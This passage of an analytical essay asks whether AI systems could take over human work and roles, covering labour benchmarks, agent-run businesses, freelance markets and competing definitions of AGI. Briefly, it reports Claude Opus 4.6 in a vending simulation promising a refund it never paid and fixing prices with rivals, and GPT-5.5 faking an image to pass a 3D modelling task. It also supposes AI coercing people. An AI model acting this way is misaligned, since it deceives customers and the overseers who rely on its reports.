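Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. Lee's median estimate for a self-sufficient AI population is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

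Lee argues mostly from the history of earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he watched sidewalk robots deliver lunches at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He says Waymo's cars also work well but are taking years to spread. Cotra replies that today's humanoids mainly lack intelligence, not better bodies, so progress in AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. The evidence from remotely controlled robots supports her view for housework, but it is much weaker evidence about months of work far from a repair shop.

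Five years looks very remote unless AI finds a way to do without robots and chip factories. The whole chain would have to run without people by early 2031, and even if demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would have had only two or three years of large-scale robot manufacturing by then. Ten years is more plausible, because companies could automate mines, factories and power stations at the same time. But it still requires robots that can do most manual work fairly soon, and then leaves only a few years to make tens of millions of them and remove people from every essential step, so "more likely than not" seems too confident for ten years. Lee's 50 years may be too long, since his examples come from companies that had neither very capable AI nor the money now going into it.

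Cotra's claim that bottlenecks would add at most a couple of years is the weakest part of her forecast. Her reasons apply to AI companies and chip designers, which adopt new software quickly. Her definition also includes mines, chemical plants and electricity grids, which replace their equipment much more slowly. AI companies could buy some of these businesses, but not the whole supply chain in a year or two.

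Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) traces the price of electronics back through every supplier to calculate how much of each dollar ultimately goes to capital, such as machines and software, rather than labour. At 100%, machines could in theory make more machines without any paid work. In July 2026 the share was flat or falling slightly. The measure is imperfect because higher profits can also raise capital's share, but it gives no sign that people are disappearing from the supply chain.

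Cotra would like someone to count those people each year by listing which tasks in the AI supply chain humans do and which machines do. The number matters well before it reaches zero, because AI systems that needed only a few thousand people might find enough who were willing or whom they could coerce. Both she and Lee can imagine an earlier stage at which AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions.

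Lee doubts that a few thousand people would ever be enough for that stage. Companies will often find it cheaper to use a simple machine for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, who might carry parts to a fixed robot arm or unload a driverless truck. If AI now needs 30 million people, automating 99% of their work would still leave enough for 300,000 people, or 3 million if the industry grew tenfold. That work would also be spread around the world, so a person at a factory in Taiwan couldn't fix a machine at a mine in Chile.

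## From single tasks to the full range of human roles

AI systems could take over many jobs while still needing people in mines and chip factories. Whether they do will depend on more than how many tasks they can complete. A bookkeeper, for example, matches invoices to payments and prepares tax returns, but she is also responsible for the accounts from year to year and must answer for any errors.

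### What a job adds to its tasks

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for twice the usual amount. Software can match it to an order and pay it. A bookkeeper who has been at the firm for years may remember that the supplier has a new clerk who often enters orders twice, and sort it out with a phone call. Such exceptions might take an hour of her week, but a system that can't recognise them still needs someone like her to watch it.

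An employer also has to trust whoever handles the bank account. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why test scores are a poor guide to whether an AI agent can be trusted. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. His team found that accuracy rose dramatically across models released over about two years, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

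The law also limits which human roles AI systems can fill. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company can accept that liability when mistakes cost it little. But the law reserves some acts for particular people, such as signing a company's audit or sentencing a criminal, and a better model would not change that.

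### Tests made from paid work

The Remote Labor Index is the most realistic large test of AI on paid work. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of the freelancers' past work. From 550 projects they kept 240, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

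An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare the result with the freelancer's and decide, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept it. Graders agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but agreement was easy to reach because nearly everything failed and most failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

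The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Other agents delivered empty files, or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In the 10 November ranking, reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each.

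Better models explain only part of this rise. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. In July, Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent inspected its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. An employer would use such a setup too, so the higher scores are realistic, but they overstate how quickly the models themselves improved.

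In the July results, success rates were flat or slightly higher on tasks that take people longer. Models could finish digital art that takes a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI could do remote work in general.

OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, produced much higher scores. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan, and other professionals compared human and AI responses without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects. GDPval's tasks mostly involve documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many freelance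 projects need several kinds of files that must be consistent with each other, such as a floor plan and a 3D model of the same house.

A newer test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best model passes 45.9% of the tasks. Its tasks have verifiable outcomes, so it can't cover work that depends on a client's taste.

All three tests leave out much of what a job involves beyond its individual tasks. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting a long time for results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models with better scores to be more useful, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do whole jobs. Epoch AI, where they work, later tried six models on real tasks from its own office.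 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small research group is a narrow sample, but its standard is closer than those of the three tests to what a job applicant faces.

### The price of a finished project

An AI system can be worth using even if it usually fails, provided that trying it is cheap. Let *H* be a freelancer's fee, *c* the cost of an AI attempt and *p* the chance that the attempt is good enough. A client who tries AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails pays, on average,

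*c* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

This is less than *H* only when *c* is less than *pH*. The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost $633. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, *pH* is $100, so a client who spent the full $150 on every attempt would have lost money. At a success rate of 41.3%, *pH* is $261, and the client would save about $110 a project.

However, AI may succeed mainly at the cheaper projects. In the first test, Manus succeeded at about six projects worth $1,720 in total, or roughly $290 each. If Fable 5.2's successes were worth the same on average, *pH* would be only about $120. The client would also have to pay someone to check the work, because automatic checking isn't yet reliable enough. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture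 of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D file.

AI is getting cheaper. Fable 5 did not always reach the $150 limit, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price per token than for the previous version. For now, whether AI saves money on a typical freelance project probably depends on how much checking the client does.

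### Agents in charge of a business

Running a shop involves many easy tasks, but someone has to take responsibility for all of them at once. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from suppliers and answered customers, while people did the physical work. It easily found suppliers of unusual goods, but it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, and gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. The value of the business fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

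A second trial, with newer models and better tools, mostly stopped the losses. Anthropic found that procedures helped more than a second agent acting as chief executive, especially requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before it promised anything. But people could still talk it into bad decisions. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its inventory and buy a PlayStation, and it lost more than $1,000.

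Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which models manage a vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000, partly by promising a customer a refund that it never sent and by fixing prices with its competitors. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to make money, and it may have detected that the customers weren't real. A human manager who behaved this way could face a lawsuit or a fine, and the business's owner would want to know early on.

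Newer models can plan a more complicated business. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the author's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties for the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan. This is far beyond anything Claudius did, but the newsletter has no customers yet, so the model hasn't been tested on serving them as Claudius was in its shop.

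### The work that remains

Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of some work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

| Share of the work sped up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | Overall gain if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
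| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If a technology makes 95% of the work instantaneous, the gain is at most 20-fold, as in Binder's example of an economy in which people still do one task in 20. Going from 95% to 99% raises that limit to 100-fold, a bigger increase than all the earlier progress produced. A technology could therefore have modest effects for years and very large ones soon afterwards, even without a sudden jump in ability.

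Software is the best place to test the formula, since programmers adopted AI early. Narayanan divides their work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering something they can take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging was only about a third of the work before AI. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30% (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). If coding is a third of the work and goes 2.8 times as fast, the formula predicts a gain of 27%.

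The match is partly luck, because 180% is the top of a range and a programmer who writes 2.8 times as much code has not necessarily saved that much time. Some of the code may be unnecessary. But the figures fit Narayanan's claim that writing code was never the main bottleneck. Downloads also did not rise in line with releases, so some of the extra software may have had few users.

The formula can also be used to calculate the minimum share of work that AI must have sped up to produce a given overall gain. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR found a speed-up in AI research at Anthropic of about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three. For a gain of 1.9, AI must have sped up at least 47% of the work, even if it made that part instantaneous, and for a gain of three, at least 67%.

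The calculation assumes a fixed list of tasks, but in practice the list changes. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering are growing as coding shrinks. AI-made first drafts can also create new work. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* describes a client who offered an illustrator about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-made pictures for a children's book, and expected each to take 15 minutes. Another freelancer spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-made tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers. But a company can sometimes drop a slow task altogether, such as a meeting that existed only to coordinate people whose work AI now does.

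### Adoption and the market for freelancers

Companies are adopting AI steadily, but with little effect so far on their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Among US firms of all sizes, AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

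Freelancing should show the effects sooner, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. A study in *Management Science*, which Search Engine Journal summarises, found that posts for the most exposed writing and coding work fell 21% relative to less exposed work within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026 and found a smaller fall of about 7% in the most exposed categories. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) stresses their finding that a freelancer's education, ratings and experience became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one.

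Beginners seem to be losing the most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the whole market fell 19.1%. Because the whole market shrank, these figures don't prove that AI caused the entire drop, but it may well explain why beginners did worse. Outside freelancing, an August update of Stanford's "Canaries" study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. This could hurt employers too, because the experts who handle exceptions learned to do so in junior jobs.

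Other freelancers are gaining work. Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, though the average contract paid 13% less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies profit when people use AI at work, so independent figures would be more convincing. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 45% of digital freelancers say they have more work than a year ago and 15% say they have less. The survey probably overstates how well freelancers are doing, since people who ran out of work and left are unlikely to be in it.

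### Roles for which people want a human

People fill stadiums to watch sprinters whom a motorbike could beat, and they follow Magnus Carlsen although chess programs play far better. The customer is paying for a human performance, so a better machine is not a substitute. The same may be true of memoirs, whose readers want to know that somebody lived through the events described.

Care is different because parents may want a person to look after their small children, and dying patients may want a person beside them, even if a robot could do every physical part of the work. These preferences are strong today, but people formed them when there was no good alternative. An AI therapist that costs a tenth as much might take most of the demand, even if nearly everyone would choose a human at the same price. Human therapy could then become a luxury, with fewer people practicing it.

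Judges, legislators and military commanders hold power over other people, who may refuse to accept a machine's decisions, however accurate. These roles don't depend on a market, so cheaper AI would not remove them. But a judge could keep her title and still lose most of her work if AI read the evidence and drafted rulings that she nearly always signed.

Preferences for human workers could support more jobs than one would expect from today's numbers. If machines made most goods very cheaply, people would have more money to spend on human teachers, musicians and waiters. This applies only to people with an income, which most of the world currently gets from a job.

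### Normal technology or general replacement

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor call AI a normal technology. They accept that it could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, but expect this to take decades, because organisations have to change before they can use it well. When factories first got electricity, owners replaced the central steam engine but kept the old layout, and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, and to rebuild factories and jobs around that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move from doing the work to directing and evaluating it, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting.

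Mazeika and colleagues think AI may be different from earlier technologies. When calculators replaced human computers, those workers could retrain for jobs that calculators couldn't do, but an AI system with general cognitive skills could do the new jobs too. The Center for AI Safety, quoted by Welingelichte Kringen, says the best score on the Remote Labor Index doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The past doublings are real, but a score of 41.3% can double only once more because the maximum is 100%, and the test leaves out a large part of remote work.

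Both views have to explain the same facts. Narayanan would expect the gap between coding activity and releases, the flat share of firms reporting any effect on profit, and the long survival of jobs that AI seemed likely to take. He points out that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted their near extinction, and that employment of translators has stayed roughly stable although machine translation was nearly as good as human translation almost a decade ago. Huxiu reports that translation projects on the freelance platform Upwork fell 20% in 2025, but freelancers there sell separate tasks, and it makes sense that those would disappear before whole jobs.

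The rise in Remote Labor Index scores is harder to reconcile with his view. He argues that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that need judgement. Yet deciding whether a client would accept a logo or an animation takes judgement, and the best score on such work rose more than 16-fold in about a year. The critic agent that improved Fable 5's results also did a little of the evaluation that he expects humans to keep doing. Still, the AI judge was wrong so often that human graders remain necessary, which supports his view.

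The new jobs that AI creates for people offer a way to tell the two views apart. In the PYMNTS survey, 36.6% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish AI-made work, and listings for such repairs on Freelancer.com rose 87% in less than a year. Normal technologies create new human jobs like these. If people still do most of this work in several years, after models have improved a great deal, Narayanan's account will look right. If AI systems take over the repairs, Mazeika and colleagues will have been right about how AI differs from calculators.

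On the evidence so far, the normal-technology view describes 2026 better. Its forecast that change will take decades is less secure because capable AI systems, unlike electricity, could help to reorganise the companies that adopt them, and new companies can start without an old structure to replace. Narayanan allows for an exception if self-improving AI causes a sudden break, but a break may not be necessary, because in the bottleneck formula steady progress on the last few tasks is enough.

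### Lost roles and lost influence

Work gives people influence as well as income. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so strikes and mass disobedience can force them to make concessions. If AI did the work, generated the state's revenue and staffed the police, those in charge would have much less reason to respond to what people want.

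This can happen without any AI system rebelling. A company that hands its purchasing to AI saves money, and its competitors have to follow. A government that relies on AI advice may get better results than one that consults its citizens. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and the effects reinforce one another, since companies that need fewer workers can also lobby for laws that suit companies without workers. Oil-dependent countries are a partial precedent, because many of their governments get little money from taxing citizens and give them little say.

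The main objection is that influence doesn't have to come from work. Pensioners do no paid work, yet they vote, own property and have a great deal of political power. If AI systems faithfully served their users, citizens could also ask their own AI to spot unfavourable laws, organise opposition and bargain for them. On this view, people would lose control only if they chose to give it away or if the systems were disloyal, a problem safety researchers already work on.

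The objection shows that losing jobs would not automatically mean losing power. But pensioners live among working people who expect to retire and so have reasons to protect pensions. Nobody knows how secure the same rights would be if almost everyone depended on them. Loyal AI systems would not necessarily help the weak, because a rich company could afford many more of them than a citizen could. Norway is an encouraging case because it had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and kept it. If that is the right comparison, a lot depends on whether countries settle who owns AI and who shares its income while governments and companies still need people's work.

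## Terms that name what a system can do

How much work and influence people keep depends partly on how capable AI becomes. Forecasters often describe this with an ability threshold, a milestone defined by what a system can do when tested. AGI is the best-known one, but people use the term for many different thresholds. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, lists two definitions from OpenAI alone: AI that is "generally smarter than humans" and, in the company's charter, "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind requires AI to match humans at most cognitive tasks, while its head, Demis Hassabis, requires it to have all the cognitive capabilities humans have.

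### Most work or every task

The charter's definition is about paid work, so it seems to include physical jobs, but it only requires AI to outperform humans at "most" of that work. Farming employs about a quarter of the world's workers and produces only about 4% of its economic output. If "most" refers to value, AI could meet the definition without being able to farm. The charter also doesn't specify whether AI has to outperform average workers or the best ones. Goldfeder and colleagues count the definition among those that are too open-ended to test.

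Profit is relatively easy to measure. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject that standard because a narrow technology can also make very large profits, as the iPhone has.

Surveys of AI researchers often use a different term, high-level machine intelligence. Katja Grace and her colleagues define it in their surveys as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They ask respondents to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being allowed to serve on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone has adopted them. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set a much lower threshold, using the same term for AI that could do most human professions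 at least as well as a typical person.

Machines that met Grace's definition could do nearly every task that people do anywhere, including mining and chipmaking, but there might be too few of them to form a self-sufficient AI population. Being able to do every task is also different from holding a role, and Grace's team asks separately when machines could do whole occupations.

### Grades of AGI

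In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other grades performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describe the grades.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
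| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso. Each system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so one that gives legal advice has to match lawyers, not the general public. A general system reaches a level only if it performs that well on most cognitive tasks, so a few brilliant results don't raise its level.

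Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the best systems around 2024 counted only as Emerging AGI. Today's systems are harder to grade because they have proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, but the best one completes only 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. At the fourth level, a system can work in the majority of human cognitive domains. This scale is more useful for studying the human niche because it can show how a system spreads from a few kinds of work to many.

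Anthony Aguirre adds a third quality, autonomy. In *Keep the Future Human*, he takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and worries most about systems that combine all three. AlphaFold is highly capable in one field and has little autonomy. A Waymo car drives itself but does nothing else. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but responds only when prompted.

Aguirre describes three levels of AGI. Weak AGI does general tasks at the level of an average person. Partial AGI does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and he suggests that OpenAI's o3 might qualify in mathematics, programming and some sciences if it had the right tools. Full AGI does roughly all intellectual tasks on its own, at expert level or above, and learns efficiently. Autonomy matters for filling human roles. A head of purchasing, for example, has to act without waiting to be asked.

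### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult in cognitive work. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by sorting mental abilities into broad groups and narrower ones, based on which test results tend to rise and fall together.

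The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. If *s*₁ is the number of points for the first ability, *s*₂ for the second and so on, the total is

*Score* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability's 10 points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10. It lost half the points for induction and the point for adaptation, which requires a player to sort cards by a rule they must work out from feedback alone.

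| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only these two models. Newer models would probably score higher. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, has learned the hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3 games from feedback, a task similar to the card-sorting test.

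It is less clear how many points Astra should get for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers use long contexts to compensate for models' lack of long-term memory, and that this does not work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. Notes saved in files last longer than a context. Astra could earn some of the 10 points if a grader accepts these files as memory. If only changes to the model count, it might still get none. The paper lets people do their own grading, so two careful graders could reach different totals for the same system.

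In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary engineering to fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses, but think memory storage will need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. A model could score above 95 and still miss nearly half the points for memory storage.

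*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points, because excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results together and takes the tenth root. Suppose a system gets full marks in nine abilities and 10% in the tenth. Its ordinary average is 91%, but its geometric mean is 79%. If it gets nothing in the tenth, the ordinary average falls only to 90%, while the geometric mean falls to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the results for each ability.

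*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, which stops developers from choosing only the tests their systems do well on. But the paper notes that covering many abilities is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions, which humans had to do to spread across the world. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with a list of 16 broad human abilities and finds six missing, mainly physical and sensory ones such as touch and coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills and the specialised know-how that particular jobs require, so a system could get a perfect score without having either.

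Some of the points also have little to do with the human niche. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. The people who settled the Arctic could not read or do calculus, so they would have lost many points that GPT-5 earned.

### Learning speed as the standard

Goldfeder and colleagues think a definition of advanced AI should be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that the existing ones each fail in at least one way. One of their targets is a measure of universal intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It adds up how well a system does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

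*Υ* = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*.

For each environment, *V* is how well the system does, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that could produce that environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most, whether or not they matter to anyone. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no system with finite resources could do well across such a vast range.

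In February 2026 they proposed superhuman adaptable intelligence instead. Such a system would have to learn to exceed humans at any human task, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Physical tasks count, and the system may consist of many specialised parts. Like Chollet's measure of intelligence, the term concerns learning, but it doesn't use human performance as the benchmark.

This standard fits the human niche better than a list of existing skills, because people mostly fill new roles by learning them. But the proposal has some of the faults its authors criticise. They would judge systems by how fast they learn but set no minimum speed, so a system that took a century to learn each job could qualify. They also don't define "useful". To confirm that a system can learn any human task, testers would need a representative sample of everything people do, and choosing one is nearly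 as hard as testing whether a system meets OpenAI's definition.

### What each definition leaves out

None of these definitions sets a minimum success rate. Percentiles don't provide one, because they compare the quality of work with other people's and don't measure its consistency. Suppose a translation system scores 100 on nine documents out of ten and zero on the tenth. Its average of 90 would beat a human translator who always scores 85, but a hospital would be wise to choose the human. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to testing reliability by giving 4 points for avoiding invented facts, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

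The definitions differ more clearly in the work they cover. The last column lists what a system meeting each definition might still be unable to do.

| Term | Tasks | Comparison | Physical work | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, not further specified | Apparently included | Farming and other low-paid work |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace) | Every task | Human workers, on quality and cost | Included | Keeping industry running, if few machines exist |
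| Competent AGI (Morris) | Most cognitive tasks | The median skilled adult | Excluded | Physical work and some office jobs |
| A score of 100 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Tests of ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | Excluded | Physical work and any trade it hasn't learned |
| Full AGI (Aguirre) | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Experts | Excluded | Physical work |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Any human task, and useful tasks beyond those | Humans, after learning | Included | Jobs it hasn't had time to learn |

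### The claim that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argue that current systems already qualify as AGI. They informally define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

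Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues consider some current systems comparable to human experts. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

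They also argue that general intelligence requires neither a body nor independent goals. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought this made him less intelligent. If the Oracle of Delphi always answered correctly but only when asked, it would be intelligent too, even without goals of its own.

Several readers of Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, found these replies too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do and then call it a human-centred bias to require a body, though controlling movement is one of the cognitive abilities humans have. Will Conner objected that intelligence and general intelligence differ. An oracle shows intelligence, but general intelligence may require a system to set new goals in new situations and pursue them as conditions change. This objection is serious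 for the human niche, because a system that answered every question correctly but never acted without being asked could not run a shop.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In principle, someone could write a table with a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. We can infer intelligence from a person's answers because we also know that a human brain produced them.

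If the table does the work, it makes no difference to an employer whether it is intelligent. But Maudlin is right that the same test result can be evidence of different things in a person and in a machine. Someone who passes a difficult law exam can almost certainly remember a client's name the following week, because these abilities go together in people. They do not always go together in AI systems. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. An exam result is therefore much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

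Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi objected that children learn language from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs, which suggests a different process. The chess comparison works for a finished skill, but it doesn't help with a job that offers few examples to learn from.

Chen and colleagues argue persuasively that current AI is general in a way that chess programs and calculators are not. Their own definition is harder to meet, since it requires a system to do almost all human cognitive tasks. When their article appeared, AI agents failed the great majority of projects in the Remote Labor Index, and in November the best agent still failed more than half.

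### One person, most people or all of humanity

Almost any individual would fail most of those projects too, since they range from architecture to animation. A common objection to demanding definitions of AGI is that they exclude most humans. If a definition requires at least average ability in each of ten independent skills, only one person in 2^10, or 1,024, would meet it. If it requires being in the top tenth in every skill, only one person in 10 billion would, which is more people than are alive. Human abilities tend to go together, so more people would qualify than these figures suggest, but the definition would still exclude nearly everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with an individual partly to avoid this problem, though they admit that a score of 100 represents mastery of everything they test, not just a college education.

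The usual reply is that the fair comparison is with humanity as a whole. Developers can run as many copies of an AI system as their hardware allows, so the range of work the copies can do together matters more than whether one copy could do everything. *From AGI to ASI* uses both standards. It defines AGI as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as exceeding large groups of human experts at virtually everything. It sets the ASI threshold that high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from groups. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models are.

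The objection is reasonable if the question is whether a system should be called intelligent, since we call people intelligent even if they can do only a few jobs. The comparison with humanity is better for judging whether AI could fill the human niche, but exceeding large groups of experts is too high a threshold, because ordinary workers do most of the world's work. A population of AI systems could take over that work if each copy did one job about as well as the person who does it now. None of the six terms describes this exactly. High-level machine intelligence comes closest, but it requires machines to be better and cheaper at every task.

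### Replacing the word

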